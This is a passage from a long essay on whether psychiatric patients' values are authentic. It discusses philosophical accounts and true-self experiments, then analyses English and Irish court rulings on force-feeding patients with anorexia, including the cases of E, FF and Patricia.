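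Prozac seems to have changed both Tess's traits and her values. She became more confident, and she was relieved to have lost her "seriousness" and her guilty watchfulness over her mother. Pugh and colleagues allow that a person can make sense of a change caused directly by a drug if she consented to the drug because she wanted to change. This condition applies only weakly to her first months on Prozac, because she had agreed to treat her remaining depression, not to acquire a new temperament. It applies better to her second prescription, which she asked for while off the drug and knowing what it did.

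In Owen's case, the coherence account gives the answer most people would expect. His contempt for the choir conflicts with what he valued for decades, and unless he can give a reason for it that he would have recognised at 49, it isn't yet his own. That supports his wife and doctors against his refusal. But suppose the depression lasts until he is seventy, and he gradually arranges his friendships, money and days around expecting nothing. His hopelessness would then begin to fit the rest of his life, and nobody could say when it became authentic.

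Hannah has had anorexia for 21 years. Pugh and colleagues accept that a chronic sufferer may have built a coherent character around anorexia and may hold its values authentically. A doctor could then cite authenticity as a reason to override a girl in her first year of illness, but not to override Hannah. It is uncomfortable that an illness should get more protection the more completely it takes over a life. Before accepting Hannah's values as authentic, however, Pugh and colleagues would ask why she wants to be thin, whether her reasons have any basis in reality, and whether the wish conflicts with other things she values. Many anorexia patients describe such a conflict, so fewer of them would pass this test than the theory suggests.

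Pugh and colleagues admit they have no easy answer for a patient with two coherent selves. If one Hannah wants to be thin and another wants to train as a nurse, the values in each set support one another. Sven Nyholm and Elizabeth O'Neill, who think authenticity concerns the present self, not its history, suggest a way to choose. If one self's values fall within the range that people generally regard as reasonable and the other's fall well outside it, we have some reason to take the first as her true self. Pugh and colleagues object that this uses other people's values to identify what is individual about Hannah, and so lets in paternalism "via the back door". In their reply, also titled *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value* (2017), Nyholm and O'Neill agree that the true self has both essentialist and existentialist components. The objection still seems right, because a doctor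 who wants to act on what most people find reasonable can say so openly, without attributing that view to Hannah.

### How observers pick out a true self

Experiments suggest that most people use something like this tie-breaker without noticing. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) asked 130 people to read about a stranger who had changed for the better, for the worse, or in a neutral way, such as in their preference for cats or dogs. Participants said whether the change came from the person's true self (the "deepest, most essential" part), from a surface self learned from society or other people, or from neither. They picked the true self more often when the change was good.

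In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated the study with 803 Americans, each of whom judged four good, four bad and four neutral changes. On average, they attributed 2.72 of the good changes to the true self, 2.14 of the bad ones and 1.46 of the neutral ones. The effect was clear, but about half as large as in the original study. In the story about alcoholism, 65 per cent saw the true self in the change for the better and 35 per cent saw it in the change for the worse. The pattern reversed in the story about a boss, where 44 per cent saw the true self in the good change and 59 per cent saw it in the bad one.

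The second study by Newman and colleagues is more troubling for anyone who decides on another person's behalf, because it varied the observer. They asked 201 liberals and conservatives about people whose views or conduct had moved in a liberal or a conservative direction. Participants tended to see the true self in changes that matched their own values. Lee and Feldman found the same, and much more strongly. They used a nine-point scale for how far a true self had emerged in the change:

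| Direction of the change | 414 liberals | 218 conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative (for example, from atheist to religious) | 4.89 | 6.63 |
| Liberal (for example, from sexist to egalitarian) | 6.11 | 5.57 |

The gap is smaller in the second row, probably because some of the "liberal" changes, such as a greedy person becoming generous, also appeal to conservatives. Newman and colleagues also asked about people who are attracted to their own sex but believe that this is wrong. Liberals were more likely to attribute the attraction to the true self, while conservatives were more likely to attribute the belief to it. This closely resembles the psychiatric cases, since one person has two opposed attitudes and observers pick the one they approve of.

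In *Addiction, Identity, Morality* (2019), Earp, Skorburg and colleagues extended this work to drug use in six experiments with 3,620 Americans. In the first, 235 participants read about Jim, a 27-year-old who had either become addicted or recovered. They rated how much he was now a different person on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average was 74 for becoming addicted and 65 for recovering. The story said almost nothing about Jim's morals, so later experiments varied them. Participants thought a person's identity changed more when drug use made him morally worse than when it made him better. Earp and colleagues concluded that people see an addicted person as having moved away from a good true self.

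Observers' moral views affect what they take to be a person's true self. According to *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (2015), whether they think his behaviour is good also seems to affect their beliefs about what he values and whether he has shown weakness of will. Courts and doctors have to judge both when a patient's wishes conflict.

### What defenders of authentic values can reply

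If people generally find their own values in others, most psychiatrists would say that Hannah's real self wants to live, whatever she was like, because they think living is better than starving. They may well be right, but their agreement would then be little evidence of what Hannah's real self wants.

People also tend to pick out good features when they judge their own true selves, according to research that Pugh and colleagues cite. Tess may have called the confident woman her real self simply because she liked that woman better. On a self-creation view, that would not be a mistake, because a person helps to make a trait her own by valuing it. The values of a judge or a husband don't have this effect, so the experiments are a bigger problem for people who decide on someone else's behalf.

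Defenders can point out that the participants were judging strangers from a few lines of text, so they may have fallen back on a general belief that people are good underneath. Owen's wife has known him for decades, and what she knows may correct that belief. None of these experiments tested people who knew the person they were judging that well. But relatives have the most to gain from a particular answer, and a psychiatrist or judge who meets a patient late in the illness may know little more than the participants did.

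The bias was also only partial. Participants still attributed more than half of the bad changes to the true self, so their approval of a change did not fully determine their judgment. A biased judgment can also be true. A mother who would call any son of hers honest may have an honest son, but we would want someone else's opinion as well.

That suggests looking for evidence that doesn't depend on the observer's approval, such as what Owen wrote and spent his time on before he fell ill, or what Tess asked for when she was off the drug. Owen's wife could also test her own claim by imagining that he had spent those fifty years gambling and bullying his children, and that the depression had made him quiet and sorry. If she would not then ask the doctors to bring back the real Owen, her claim was about which Owen is better, not which is real. She might still be right that he should have treatment,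 but she would need to defend it on that ground.

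## The English rulings on force-feeding, from E in 2012 to FF in 2025

Since 2012, judges in England and Wales have published more than a dozen rulings on treating people with eating disorders against their will. Butler-Cole, Wenban-Smith and Kohn (2024), in *Anorexia*, set out the facts of those up to 2023. In most of them, the judge found that the patient lacked capacity, so her refusal did not settle the matter, but still declined to order force. The outcomes seem to have depended much more on whether the judge thought feeding would work than on what the patient really valued, even though the best interests test requires judges to consider her wishes, beliefs and values.

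### E and her two advance decisions

E was a 32-year-old former medical student with severe anorexia, a personality disorder, and a dependence on alcohol and prescribed opiates. She had suffered sexual abuse as a child. Doctors had detained her about ten times in six years. By the spring of 2012 she had eaten no solid food for over a year, and staff in a community hospital were keeping her comfortable while she starved. Her doctors and parents agreed that further treatment would not help her. 39 Essex Chambers' *A Local Authority v E & Others* (2012) quotes a letter in which her parents asked for her to have some control over the last phase of her life and wrote that she had no hope of achieving the things she would value.

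According to Mental Health Law Online's *Re E (Medical treatment)*, the local authority went to court on 18 May 2012 to have E's position investigated. The judge, Peter Jackson J, first asked whether E could decide for herself. She understood that refusing food would kill her, but he found that her need to avoid gaining weight overpowered every other thought, so she could not weigh the decision. He also relied on her physical weakness and on the strong sedatives she was taking as part of the palliative care she wanted. Because he found that she lacked capacity, she could not legally insist on that care.

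E had tried to refuse treatment in advance. English law allows an adult with capacity to make an *advance decision*, a refusal of treatment that binds doctors if she later loses capacity. In July 2011, she signed a statement refusing resuscitation and any treatment to prolong her life. Within days, doctors detained her and fed her through a tube in her stomach wall. The judge held that she had lacked capacity when she signed, citing the professionals' confusion about her capacity at the time and her parents' doubts about what she intended.

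Her second attempt was much more careful. She reluctantly accepted the feeding to improve her chances of persuading doctors that she had capacity, and by October her body mass index (BMI) had reached 15, still below the healthy minimum of 18.5 for most adults. She took legal advice and signed a new document in front of her mother and an independent mental health advocate. In it, she asked for pain relief but no tube feeding or life support if she was close to death. She added that nobody should treat later behaviour that seemed to contradict the document as a change of mind. Doctors detained her again on the day she signed it.

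Jackson J accepted that the October document met the legal formalities and that doctors at the time generally thought she had capacity. But nobody had fully assessed her capacity, and he thought a full assessment was necessary for such a momentous decision, made on the day doctors were detaining her. He also doubted that a thorough assessment would have found that she had capacity.

This is hard on E, because the Act presumes capacity and only professionals could have supplied the missing assessment. In the judge's favour, a woman with a BMI of 15 is still starved, and the fear that stopped E from weighing the decision in 2012 may well have been there in 2011. But nobody tested for it at the time, and the resulting uncertainty counted against her.

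### A year of feeding, if the state would pay

E had no valid advance decision, so the judge had to choose for her between letting her die in comfort and sending her to the country's leading eating disorder unit for a year or more of tube feeding, with staff restraining or sedating her when she resisted. *Re E (Medical Treatment)*, a case summary, gives her chance of full recovery as 20 to 30 per cent. E had told one of her doctors that feeding felt like reliving the childhood abuse about four times an hour. The independent expert, Dr Ty Glover, conceded that such treatment can look barbaric, but he thought E was ambivalent: "E does not want to eat. I don't think she wants to die."

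Jackson J ordered that E be force-fed for "not less than a year", according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Judge orders that anorexic woman can be force-fed* (2012). He said he would not have overruled her wishes if further treatment had been futile. He was also influenced by her parents' position, which was sceptical of the treatment but not flatly opposed. And he relied on a promise of services and funding that E had never had before. He wrote that the state was now "honour-bound" to provide them. By his own account, he would have decided the other way without that commitment, even though E's values would have been the same.

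The barrister Barbara Hewson, in *Bleak prognosis makes force-feeding ruling questionable*, objected that the feeding might kill E, and that if E survived she would still be miserable. 39 Essex Chambers compares E with Kerrie Wooltorton, a 26-year-old with a personality disorder who had poisoned herself and refused the dialysis that could have saved her. Doctors judged that Wooltorton had capacity and let her die. E's doctors had also thought she had capacity when she signed her second refusal, but her case went to court.

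The judgment could only authorise treatment, and when 39 Essex Chambers published its summary, it was not known whether doctors had gone on to detain E for the feeding. Her case therefore shows what a judge was willing to impose for a 20 to 30 per cent chance of success, but not how often such treatment succeeds.

### Five patients whom judges declined to have fed by force

In the next five cases, doctors expected far less from force than Glover had in E's case:

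| Patient | History | BMI or weight | What doctors expected from force |
|---|---|---|---|
| L (2012) | 29, in hospital for about 90 per cent of the time since she was 14 | BMI 7.7 | Sedation would almost certainly kill her |
| X (2014) | A young woman, ill for 14 years, with 45 admissions | BMI about 12.5 | No lasting gain, and heavier drinking afterwards |
| W (2016) | 28, ill for 20 years, about 10 of them in hospital | BMI 12.6 | Almost no prospect of change |
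| Z (2016) | 46, diagnosed at 15 | BMI 9.5 | No lasting recovery, and a risk of death under sedation |
| AB (2020) | 28, ill since she was 13 | 25.8 kg | Probably futile, and might kill her |

L's organs were already failing. 39 Essex Chambers' *The NHS Trust v L & Others* reports that her detention had ended months earlier, after compulsory treatment had only reinforced her disorder. Eleanor King J ruled that doctors should give L food and fluids only if she agreed, but could use minimal force to give her sugar if her blood sugar fell dangerously low. L lacked capacity to decide about either treatment. Giving her sugar was quick and could save her life that day, while sedating her for feeding would probably have killed her.

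X drank heavily and had advanced liver disease. Feeding a patient like her is meant to keep her alive while talking therapy treats the anorexia, but X had always refused therapy. Her doctors thought another admission would lead her to drink more after discharge and die sooner. She did not want to die, but according to IBTimes UK's *British Judge Rules Against Force-Feeding Anorexic Woman*, she wrote to the judge asking to spend her last days "doing nice things". The experts thought she lacked capacity to decide about food but had capacity to decide about alcohol, because how much she drank depended on what was happening in her life.

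Peter Jackson J, who had ordered the feeding of E four years earlier, also decided W's case. W wanted to go back to education and, above all, to make her own decisions. She also wanted the hospital to take her back if living at home failed. The judge approved her discharge with support in the community, but without a promise of readmission. He explained that the health board's position was "not now" rather than "not ever". W therefore got the part of what she wanted that her doctors already supported. He called this arrangement the least bad option for her, because neither doctors nor a court could make her better.

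Z believed she would do better at home with her parents, and they agreed. Hayden J did not need to share that belief to choose discharge, because restraint, sedation and discharge all seemed likely to end in her death. He thought he was choosing between three forms of palliative care.

No unit was offering to force-feed X or W, and a judge cannot make a doctor give treatment that the doctor considers inappropriate. The Court of Appeal has since limited how far hospitals can rely on that rule. Solicitors Journal's *Townsend v Epsom and St Helier* describes the 2026 case of Robert Barnor, a 68-year-old with severe brain damage, whose hospital treated ending his dialysis as a purely clinical decision. The court held that every treatment decision for an adult without capacity is a best interests decision, and that a judge must make it if the family and the doctors cannot agree. A patient's wishes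 and values should therefore be considered even when doctors offer only one option, though this may not change much because a judge still cannot make them offer another.

### An "overvalued idea"

By the time of her hearing, AB could have died at any moment, and her parents and doctors agreed with her that she should not be force-fed. Roberts J still had to decide whether AB had capacity, and to do so she tried to distinguish the illness from AB's own outlook.

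A doctor told the court that AB had "an overvalued idea", a term psychiatrists use for an unreasonable belief that dominates a person's thinking without being a delusion. Roberts J held that this idea came directly from the illness and overwhelmed AB's thinking, so it was not part of the "values or outlook" that AB was entitled to bring to the decision. She accepted that AB had sound reasons for refusing more tube feeding, because AB remembered earlier admissions, but found that an irrational fear had impaired her judgment about gaining weight. Roberts J thought the clearest sign of that impairment was that AB did not want to die and saw many reasons to go on living.

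This partly works, because the conflict was between AB's own wishes, so Roberts J did not have to infer from the diagnosis, or from her own disapproval, that the fear was foreign to AB. But a hunger striker can also want to live and still put a cause first, and few people would say that he lacks capacity. Roberts J's stronger point is that AB was powerless to act on her wish to live. That is a claim about self-control, and a doctor could check it by watching whether AB ever managed to eat when she had resolved to. It leaves open whether the fear was part of who AB was. Roberts J may have noticed this, because she added that it did not matter whether one called the problem an overvalued idea or a compulsion, since she was concerned with its effect on AB.

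Other judges have drawn the line in very different places. In 2023, in the case of Beatrice, a 50-year-old woman, Mostyn J held that objectively nothing could be weighed in favour of starvation. On that view, anyone who chooses to starve has failed to weigh the decision, whatever their reasons, and the Act's protection for unwise decisions would help them very little. The better evidence before him was that Beatrice believed her skeletal body was fat.

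Hayden J took nearly the opposite view in 2022, in the case of Q, a 50-year-old with bulimia who had made an advance decision refusing treatment for dangerously low potassium. Glover, again the independent expert, argued that Q's ability to weigh life-and-death decisions must be impaired because she placed little value on her own life. Hayden J replied that this did not follow, since someone with motor neurone disease might also place little value on living and still weigh the decision very carefully. He thought Q's decision unwise and likely to hasten her death, but he upheld it because it was hers. The court in E's case had not upheld her advance decision.

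The finding about capacity made no practical difference for AB, because her refusal was binding if she had capacity, and feeding her was probably futile if she didn't. The same was true of ER, a 49-year-old woman dying of kidney failure, whom Lieven J found to lack capacity "with considerable reluctance" in 2021. Whose values a refusal expresses matters most when the treatment might work.

### LV: seven weeks under sedation

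LV was 20 and had anorexia, autism, severe depression and anxiety. In February 2025, seven staff in a specialist unit were restraining her twice a day to feed her through a tube, but she was still starving because she had learned to bring most of the feed back up. Her BMI was just over 11, and her doctors expected her to die within days or weeks. They asked the court to let them move her to intensive care and feed her under general anaesthetic. *Feeding under sedation for anorexia nervosa* (White, 2025) reports their warning that LV might lose up to a tenth of her muscle every week, be left permanently too weak to move her limbs, or die of an infection. The doctors still unanimously supported the plan, and Morgan J agreed, because the alternative was LV's imminent death.

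LV's own view played little part. She was too ill to speak to the Official Solicitor, who represented her, before the February hearing, and they had still not spoken by April. Morgan J was uneasy about this and said repeatedly that the court should not treat LV as a child. In 2022, Morgan J had authorised three to seven days of feeding under anaesthetic for a 17-year-old known as Amy, who would not engage with her guardian in the case. In that case, the judge at least had evidence that Amy had once hoped for a particular career and encouraged her brothers and sisters in theirs, and treated this as a sign that Amy wanted to live.

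At first the treatment went better than expected. After nearly seven weeks in intensive care, LV's BMI was 13.5. By 1 May it had fallen to 12.2, and by 16 June to 11.7, so she had lost most of the weight she had gained. But she was still alive, four months after her doctors had expected her to die without the treatment.

LV wanted to go to a specialist eating disorder unit. The only unit that might take her required her eating to improve first, and she was unlikely to improve on a general ward. Nobody had agreed to pay for the place. Morgan J called this "a dismal state of affairs" and ordered the NHS body responsible for funding to explain its plans by 2 July. White knew of no later hearing when she wrote in November, and hoped LV had got her place.

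### FF: an end to force and to the threat of it

FF had a university degree, a dry sense of humour and a pet rabbit. Doctors diagnosed her with anorexia at 18. Sixteen years later, she had spent much of her adult life in hospital and had eaten no solid food for about three years. She called food and medicine poison and compared forced feeding to rape, which she had also experienced. McKendrick (2025) describes up to eight staff in arm guards and spit shields holding her down in *Leeds and York Partnership NHS Foundation Trust v FF & Anor*.

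Nobody had fed FF by tube since February 2024. She drank supplements because she knew that staff would use force if she stopped for 48 hours. She had gained about four pounds in nearly 17 months under this arrangement. Her clinician of 15 years described three options. Staff could feed her by force until she reached a healthy weight, which would take about a year and involve restraining her up to three times a day. They could continue the current arrangement, or they could stop using or threatening force, keep offering treatment, and accept that she would probably die. The clinician, an outside psychiatrist and FF's father all preferred the last option.

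McKendrick approved it. He accepted that feeding was not futile as a way to keep FF alive, but he held that feeding her under threat was futile as a treatment for anorexia, and extremely burdensome. This follows from the *Aintree* judgment, under which a treatment is worthwhile if it could restore a life that the patient would value. Futility in this sense depends partly on the patient's values, even if judges usually measure it by weight gained and lost. FF was still detained, so McKendrick also declared, for much the same reasons, that her clinician was right not to feed her under the Mental Health Act.

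FF's wishes were much less clear than the order suggests. McKendrick was clear that she wanted to stay alive and wanted the "torture" to stop. But he also quoted a diary entry from two days before the judgment, in which she begged several times to stay detained and said that she did not want the choice. He did not mention this plea in his paragraph on her wishes. Her clinician had explained that FF sought out coercion and fiercely resisted it, and that she believed she had to look ill to deserve care. On that account, she wrote the entry out of fear that everyone was giving up on her, and the clinician's promise to stay involved in her care was a better answer to that fear than restraint. This seems to me a plausible interpretation of FF's illness, though others are possible.

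If FF meant what she wrote, the court overrode her current wish based on other people's understanding of her, as courts do when they order feeding.

Some evidence supported the clinician's hope that FF might choose to live. Novak and Murphy (2025), who observed the hearing, report in *No more force (or threat of force) to compel feeding of woman* that she had accepted treatment and gained weight when a lung infection threatened her life. They also report her father's account that in 2021 FF noticed the illness returning and asked her GP for help, but the GP told her that her BMI was too high for a referral. Her father dated her steep decline from then.

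### What seems to decide these cases

Nearly all of these patients objected to force, and most of them also wanted to live, so different values are unlikely to explain why Jackson J had E fed and let W go home. The treatment's chance of success explains it better. It also fits two cases from 2021 and 2022 in which judges declined to order more treatment by force. RD, who was 37, lost weight as soon as she left hospital and eventually stopped gaining it even on the ward. BG, who was 19, had been through more than 1,000 tube feeds under restraint. Her judge distinguished her from E because the experts agreed that nothing more could help her.

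A rival explanation is that judges follow doctors. In the cases of L, X, W, Z, AB, RD, BG, LV and FF, the court approved what the treating team had proposed, and E's case is the clear exception. The two explanations are hard to separate because doctors usually ask to stop treatment when they think it has failed. Either way, the rulings depend heavily on a few psychiatrists' forecasts. Glover was the independent expert in eight of the cases that Butler-Cole and colleagues list.

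Those forecasts depend on what services are available. E's prospects improved when the authorities promised to pay for her care, and LV's worsened while she waited for a bed. A judge may find further treatment futile partly because nobody is offering anything better.

These rulings don't mean that English doctors rarely use force, because they can feed a detained patient under the Mental Health Act without asking the Court of Protection. BG's thousand feeds took place before her judge ruled. Courts are still receiving applications to stop force-feeding. *Steadying the ship* (White, 2026) describes a hearing in June 2026 at which an NHS trust asked for a declaration that it could lawfully leave a woman with anorexia undetained and not force-feed her. The judge, Theis J, planned to list the factors that trusts should consider before making such applications. Patricia's case, in which judges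 reached opposite results about the same woman, was also back in court that summer.

It is reasonable for judges to put so much weight on the prospect of success. If feeding would only prolong a patient's suffering, nobody has to decide which of her wishes are authentic before stopping. But that question still matters for a patient whom feeding might save. Of the adults, E and LV were the ones whose treatment seemed most worth trying, so their views mattered most. E had written hers down twice, but the court ruled against her, and it authorised LV's treatment without hearing from her.

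### An Irish judge and a long-standing refusal

In May 2026, the Irish High Court gave a patient's refusal a more explicit role. The patient, known as P.J., was a frail 78-year-old man with severe depression and psychotic symptoms. He had broken several bones and was refusing most meals. Irish Legal News' *High Court* reports that involuntary electroconvulsive therapy had helped him only briefly. In February 2025, his psychiatrist had put a letter on his chart recording that P.J. wanted staff to offer treatment but never force it. The letter was not a valid advance directive because the psychiatrist thought P.J. lacked capacity at the time.

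P.J. also refused to take part in capacity assessments. Egan J did not count this against him, but she found that he lacked capacity because he did not believe what doctors told him about the consequences of refusing. She still ruled that the doctors could lawfully withhold resuscitation, forced feeding and other coercive treatment, although he would probably die sooner. The Irish Times reports that she gave "considerable weight" to his long-standing will and preference. She said her order reflected his long-standing values. She was deciding whether the doctors' plan was lawful, and said she was not carrying out a best interests analysis.

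This decision is less clearly based on authentic values than it seems. The refusals that Irish Legal News describes date from 2024 onwards, when P.J. was already ill, and Egan J found that he had made them without being able to weigh the consequences. Long-lasting depression can sustain a refusal for years. Egan J also accepted that forced feeding would probably bring no lasting benefit and that restraint might well injure him, so an English judge could have reached the same result on grounds of futility. She authorised his continued detention, so his preferences determined his medical treatment but not his liberty.

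Two months later, another Irish judge, Conor Dignam, rejected an advance healthcare directive in which a woman had opposed psychiatric treatment even if going without it put her life at risk (The Irish Times, *Mentally ill woman's advanced healthcare directive ruled invalid by High Court*, 2026). P.J.'s case suggests that a directive like hers might still count as evidence of what she wants, even though it cannot bind her doctors.

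## Patricia: two opposite rulings on the same woman

In most of the English cases, judges declined to order forced treatment because they thought it would not work. Patricia's case is harder to explain that way. Two judges heard much the same history of failed treatment. In 2023 Moor J ruled that nobody was to treat her against her wishes, and in 2025 Arbuthnot J lifted his orders. Patricia opposed the change, and she told both judges that she wanted to live.

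Arbuthnot (2025) sets out the history in *Patricia's Father & Ors v Patricia*. Patricia developed anorexia at about ten. Doctors later diagnosed autism with a profile of pathological demand avoidance, a strong tendency to resist what other people ask or expect. By 2023 she had had 27 stays in specialist eating disorder units, and staff had fed her by tube under restraint six times. She had spent about eight months at home in 13 years. In 2019 she left one unit weighing about 39 kg, knowing she would have to return if she lost more than 2 kg, and was back in hospital within three weeks.

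In 2022 she agreed to tube feeding for a few days to avoid being detained, and afterwards told a doctor that it was a bit unpleasant but no big deal. Moor J thought the feeding had worked only because she agreed to it. Arbuthnot J took it as a sign that forced feeding might be less terrible than Patricia expected.

### The orders of 2023

In November 2022 everyone at a meeting about Patricia's care agreed that specialist units should stop treating her. An NHS trust then asked the court to approve a plan for her to go home and have life-saving treatment only if she wanted it. By May she was close to death, and the trust had changed its mind. In *Z NHS Foundation Trust & Anor v Patricia & Ors*, Moor (2023) describes how three doctors asked him to approve feeding under restraint because her liver seemed to be failing. One was the psychiatrist Paul Robinson, who had written in February that this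 would be extremely unpleasant and was unlikely to work. He now said he would not let a patient of his die of anorexia. Under questioning, he effectively accepted that on his view it would never be right to stop treatment.

Patricia told the judge that force-feeding was torture and that she would "down tools" as soon as anyone imposed it. She had also promised to eat more, and had gone from 700 to 1,200 calories a day in under a week. Moor J changed his mind more than once as he listened. In the end he refused to authorise force, partly because she had kept her promise and partly because he expected any gain from force-feeding to be short-lived.

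Her improvement was also short-lived. In *Patricia (No 4), Re*, on 2 October 2023, Moor (2023) extended the ban to every hospital admission and to all medical treatment she did not want. He feared that she might be about to die, and wrote that the order gave her "the autonomy that she has craved". He set no date for reviewing the order.

### The family's application

Patricia lived, but no specialist unit would take her on terms she accepted. Some cited the court's ruling, others her extreme malnutrition. In January 2025, her hospital and a local unit tried a plan that she had helped to write. She was to eat 1,200 calories a day of foods she had agreed to, with specialist staff on hand for 14 hours a day, and the unit closed three of its beds to provide them. They ended the plan after eight days because she could not keep to it. In February, a specialist unit offered her a place if she complied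 with treatment, and she turned it down.

By March she weighed about 19 kg and had a BMI between seven and eight. Her parents and aunt believed the hospital was about to send her to a care home to die, and they went to court. At first they asked for forced feeding up to a full weight of about 50 kg. No unit would commit to that, and two specialist restraint companies said holding her down would be too dangerous. The remaining question was whether the 2023 orders should stand, and Arbuthnot J lifted them on 31 July.

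### Two wishes at the same time

On 28 February 2025 Patricia texted her aunt that she did not want to die. She wanted to "walk up mountains", swim in the sea and go to parties. She also emailed the judge's clerk repeatedly, most recently on 14 July, to say that a unit could help her only if the orders stayed in place and that without them she would fight. She had held both wishes for years and expressed them in her own words, so nobody had to choose between an earlier Patricia and the present one. Doughty Street Chambers' *Court of Protection removes barriers for anorexic woman to receive life-saving treatment* (2025) reports a related argument by the family's barrister, Oliver Lewis. He said it was a mistake to see the case as Patricia's wishes against other people's views of her welfare, because her own wishes and values were more complicated.

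In principle, Patricia could both live and avoid force by eating enough, and she kept proposing to do this. The two wishes conflicted because she did not manage it. There was also fairly good evidence against her prediction that pressure would only make her worse. Her own plan had collapsed in January, when there was no threat of force, but she gained about three kilograms while the 2025 case was going on, and Arbuthnot J had no doubt that the case was the reason.

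Arbuthnot J thought the harms and benefits of lifting the orders were "nearly equal". Patricia might stop eating altogether, and the best realistic outcome was a small gain in weight that she might lose again. But she would probably die very soon if nothing changed, and she did not want to die. The judge gave more weight to that risk than to the psychological harm of exposing Patricia to force. This is a reasonable way to rank the two wishes without deciding which was authentic, since death would end her chances of getting anything else she wanted. The judge also relied on weaker arguments about where the refusal came from.

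### Did the anorexia "call the shots"?

In paragraph 167, Arbuthnot J agreed with Lewis that by respecting Patricia's autonomy in 2023, the court had let her anorexia "call the shots". This suggests that the court had followed the illness instead of Patricia. In the next paragraph, the judge wrote that Patricia had never had values or beliefs that were not "enmeshed" with her anorexia. She had made a similar point earlier about the evidence of Ali Ibrahim, a psychiatrist called by the family, who said that values driven by the illness do not come from the authentic self. The judge observed that such values would be hard to separate from the authentic self in someone who had been ill since she was about ten.

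If Patricia's values were all enmeshed with the illness, she had no separate values for the anorexia to override. Her wish to travel would be enmeshed too, so the judge could not prefer it on the ground that it was free of the illness.

The two paragraphs are consistent if the first is about control. A woman's fear of flying may be entirely her own and still determine where she goes on holiday, whatever else she had planned. Patricia's fear of gaining weight could likewise override every other aim she had, whether or not it was part of her. The judge added that Patricia valued her life and liked to imagine travelling, so the judge seems to have thought Patricia had other aims. The failure of the January plan supports this reading, because Patricia could not follow rules she had helped to write.

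This reading explains why Patricia could not make herself eat enough, but it doesn't show that her objection to being force-fed came from the same fear. According to the judge, the professional witnesses agreed that it did. But staff had force-fed Patricia six times, and she remembered agonising pain. Someone without anorexia who had been through that might dread a seventh time just as much.

Patricia said she objected to the restraint and the trauma, not to the calories. Arbuthnot J did not believe her, partly because Patricia had said that the tube feeding in 2022 was not too bad. That episode seems to fit Patricia's account better than the judge's, since she took the calories when nobody was holding her down. But clinicians described her bargaining over every item on a menu to bring the calories down, even when nobody was threatening her with force, so she probably objected to the calories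 as well.

The judge also attributed Patricia's failure to connect eating with living to her anorexia "or" to her autism and demand avoidance. If autism was part of the cause, blaming the anorexia alone was too simple. As in JK's case, nobody could point to a Patricia without autism who wanted something else.

### An "impossible burden"

The Official Solicitor, who represents people unable to conduct their own cases, argued that the 2023 orders had put an "impossible burden" on Patricia. Arbuthnot J adopted the phrase in paragraphs 160 and 161, meaning that the orders made treatment depend on Patricia's agreement, which her anorexia prevented her from giving. But Patricia wrote that she needed "the security of the order". She could have been wrong about that, but in that case the "burden" was a conclusion about what was good for her rather than a description of how she experienced the orders.

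The burden also gave Arbuthnot J a legal reason to reopen the case. She held that she should respect the earlier decision unless circumstances had changed, there was persuasive new evidence, or the earlier judgment did not clearly cover the situation. She thought the last exception applied because the court in 2023 could not have anticipated how Patricia would react to its decision. This is doubtful, since Moor already knew by October 2023 that Patricia was eating less again, and he wrote that her decline had been clearly foreseeable in May. He does not seem to have foreseen that she would survive for another year and a half, still wanting to live, while units turned her away partly because of his orders. That is a better reason for reopening the case, and Arbuthnot J mentioned it too. She still called the 2023 decisions clearly right for Patricia at the time.

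Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *When does a Court of Protection order do more harm than good?* supports her on the main point, suggesting that a judge may be abdicating responsibility by handing the decision back to a patient whose wishes are profoundly ambivalent. This is persuasive about eating, since Patricia wanted the results of gaining weight without the weight itself, but less so about restraint, which she had consistently opposed.

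### After the ruling

The judge removed a prohibition on force-feeding Patricia and left the treatment to whichever unit admitted her, hoping for "a collaborative treatment plan". The BBC's headline, *Doctors can force-feed anorexic woman, court rules*, could give the impression that the judge had chosen force. The hospital consultant in charge of Patricia's care still thought that force was not in her best interests.

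In September 2025 a specialist unit run by Cygnet, a hospital company, admitted Patricia under the Mental Health Act. According to Peel, she was at first supposed to have supplement drinks four or five times a day, and staff fed her by tube if she fell short, which happened more and more often. In March 2026 a tribunal refused to end her detention. From 1 July staff fed her only by tube, twice a day, using restraint and sedation. They gave her nothing by mouth, although she was willing to eat and drink. This had never happened in her 17 years of treatment. Cygnet said that she had not been gaining enough weight and that nothing less would work. Patricia called it a false choice between forced feeding and no feeding, and proposed changes to the plan.

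She asked the Court of Protection to stop the feeding, but on 23 July 2026 Peel J ruled that the court had no power to do so. Cygnet had meanwhile given notice that it could not keep treating her, for reasons unrelated to her condition or conduct, so other NHS bodies were looking for a new placement.

At the time of the ruling, witnesses expected Patricia to die soon. She was still alive a year later, which counts in favour of lifting the orders. But she was supervised day and night and could not leave the hospital grounds, so she was still far from the life she had described to her aunt. She was also getting the treatment she had most feared. Arbuthnot J had not ordered that treatment, but had lifted the only order preventing it.

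One NHS trust argued in 2025 that that order did not formally stop doctors from detaining Patricia. If Peel J is right about the court's powers, the order might not have stopped them from feeding her once she was detained. Some units may therefore have turned her away because of a restriction that would not have applied to them.

### Who took part, and when anyone looked again

Patricia's parents were not parties to the 2023 case, and later said they had not understood what the decisions meant. Her father said in evidence in May that the thought of her being held down was terrifying but the thought of her dying was worse. Neither parent was at the October hearing. Moor noted that they knew about it and, in his view, "really accept the inevitable". Seventeen months later they were in court trying to reverse his decision. If they had been parties, they could have argued against the orders at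 the time, or appealed.

The orders also stayed in place too long without review. Mental Capacity Law and Policy argues that they became a barrier because people took them to be permanently binding, and contrasts them with the order in FF's case, which the judge framed to allow for a material change. It adds that whoever brings such a case must keep asking whether the decision still serves the patient. An NHS trust had brought Patricia's case, but her family took it back to court, with a barrister working unpaid. A fixed review date would have made this easier, but it would also have had a drawback, because Patricia said that the mere possibility of a change stopped her sleeping, gave her nosebleeds and led her to bang her head against a wall.

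Unlike LV, Patricia could speak to the judges herself. Moor J found her evidence extremely important, and Arbuthnot J met her twice and quoted her emails at length. But she had much more legal help in May 2023 than in 2025. At the earlier hearing, everyone accepted that she could conduct her own case, and her barrister cross-examined the doctors on her instructions. In 2025 the judge found that she could no longer conduct her case, and the Official Solicitor represented her. The Official Solicitor passed on her objections but argued that lifting the orders was in her best interests, even though she was begging the judge not to lift them. She had first learned of the case through an email from a hospital staff member who thought her family had already told her.

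### *Townsend* and the duty to go to court

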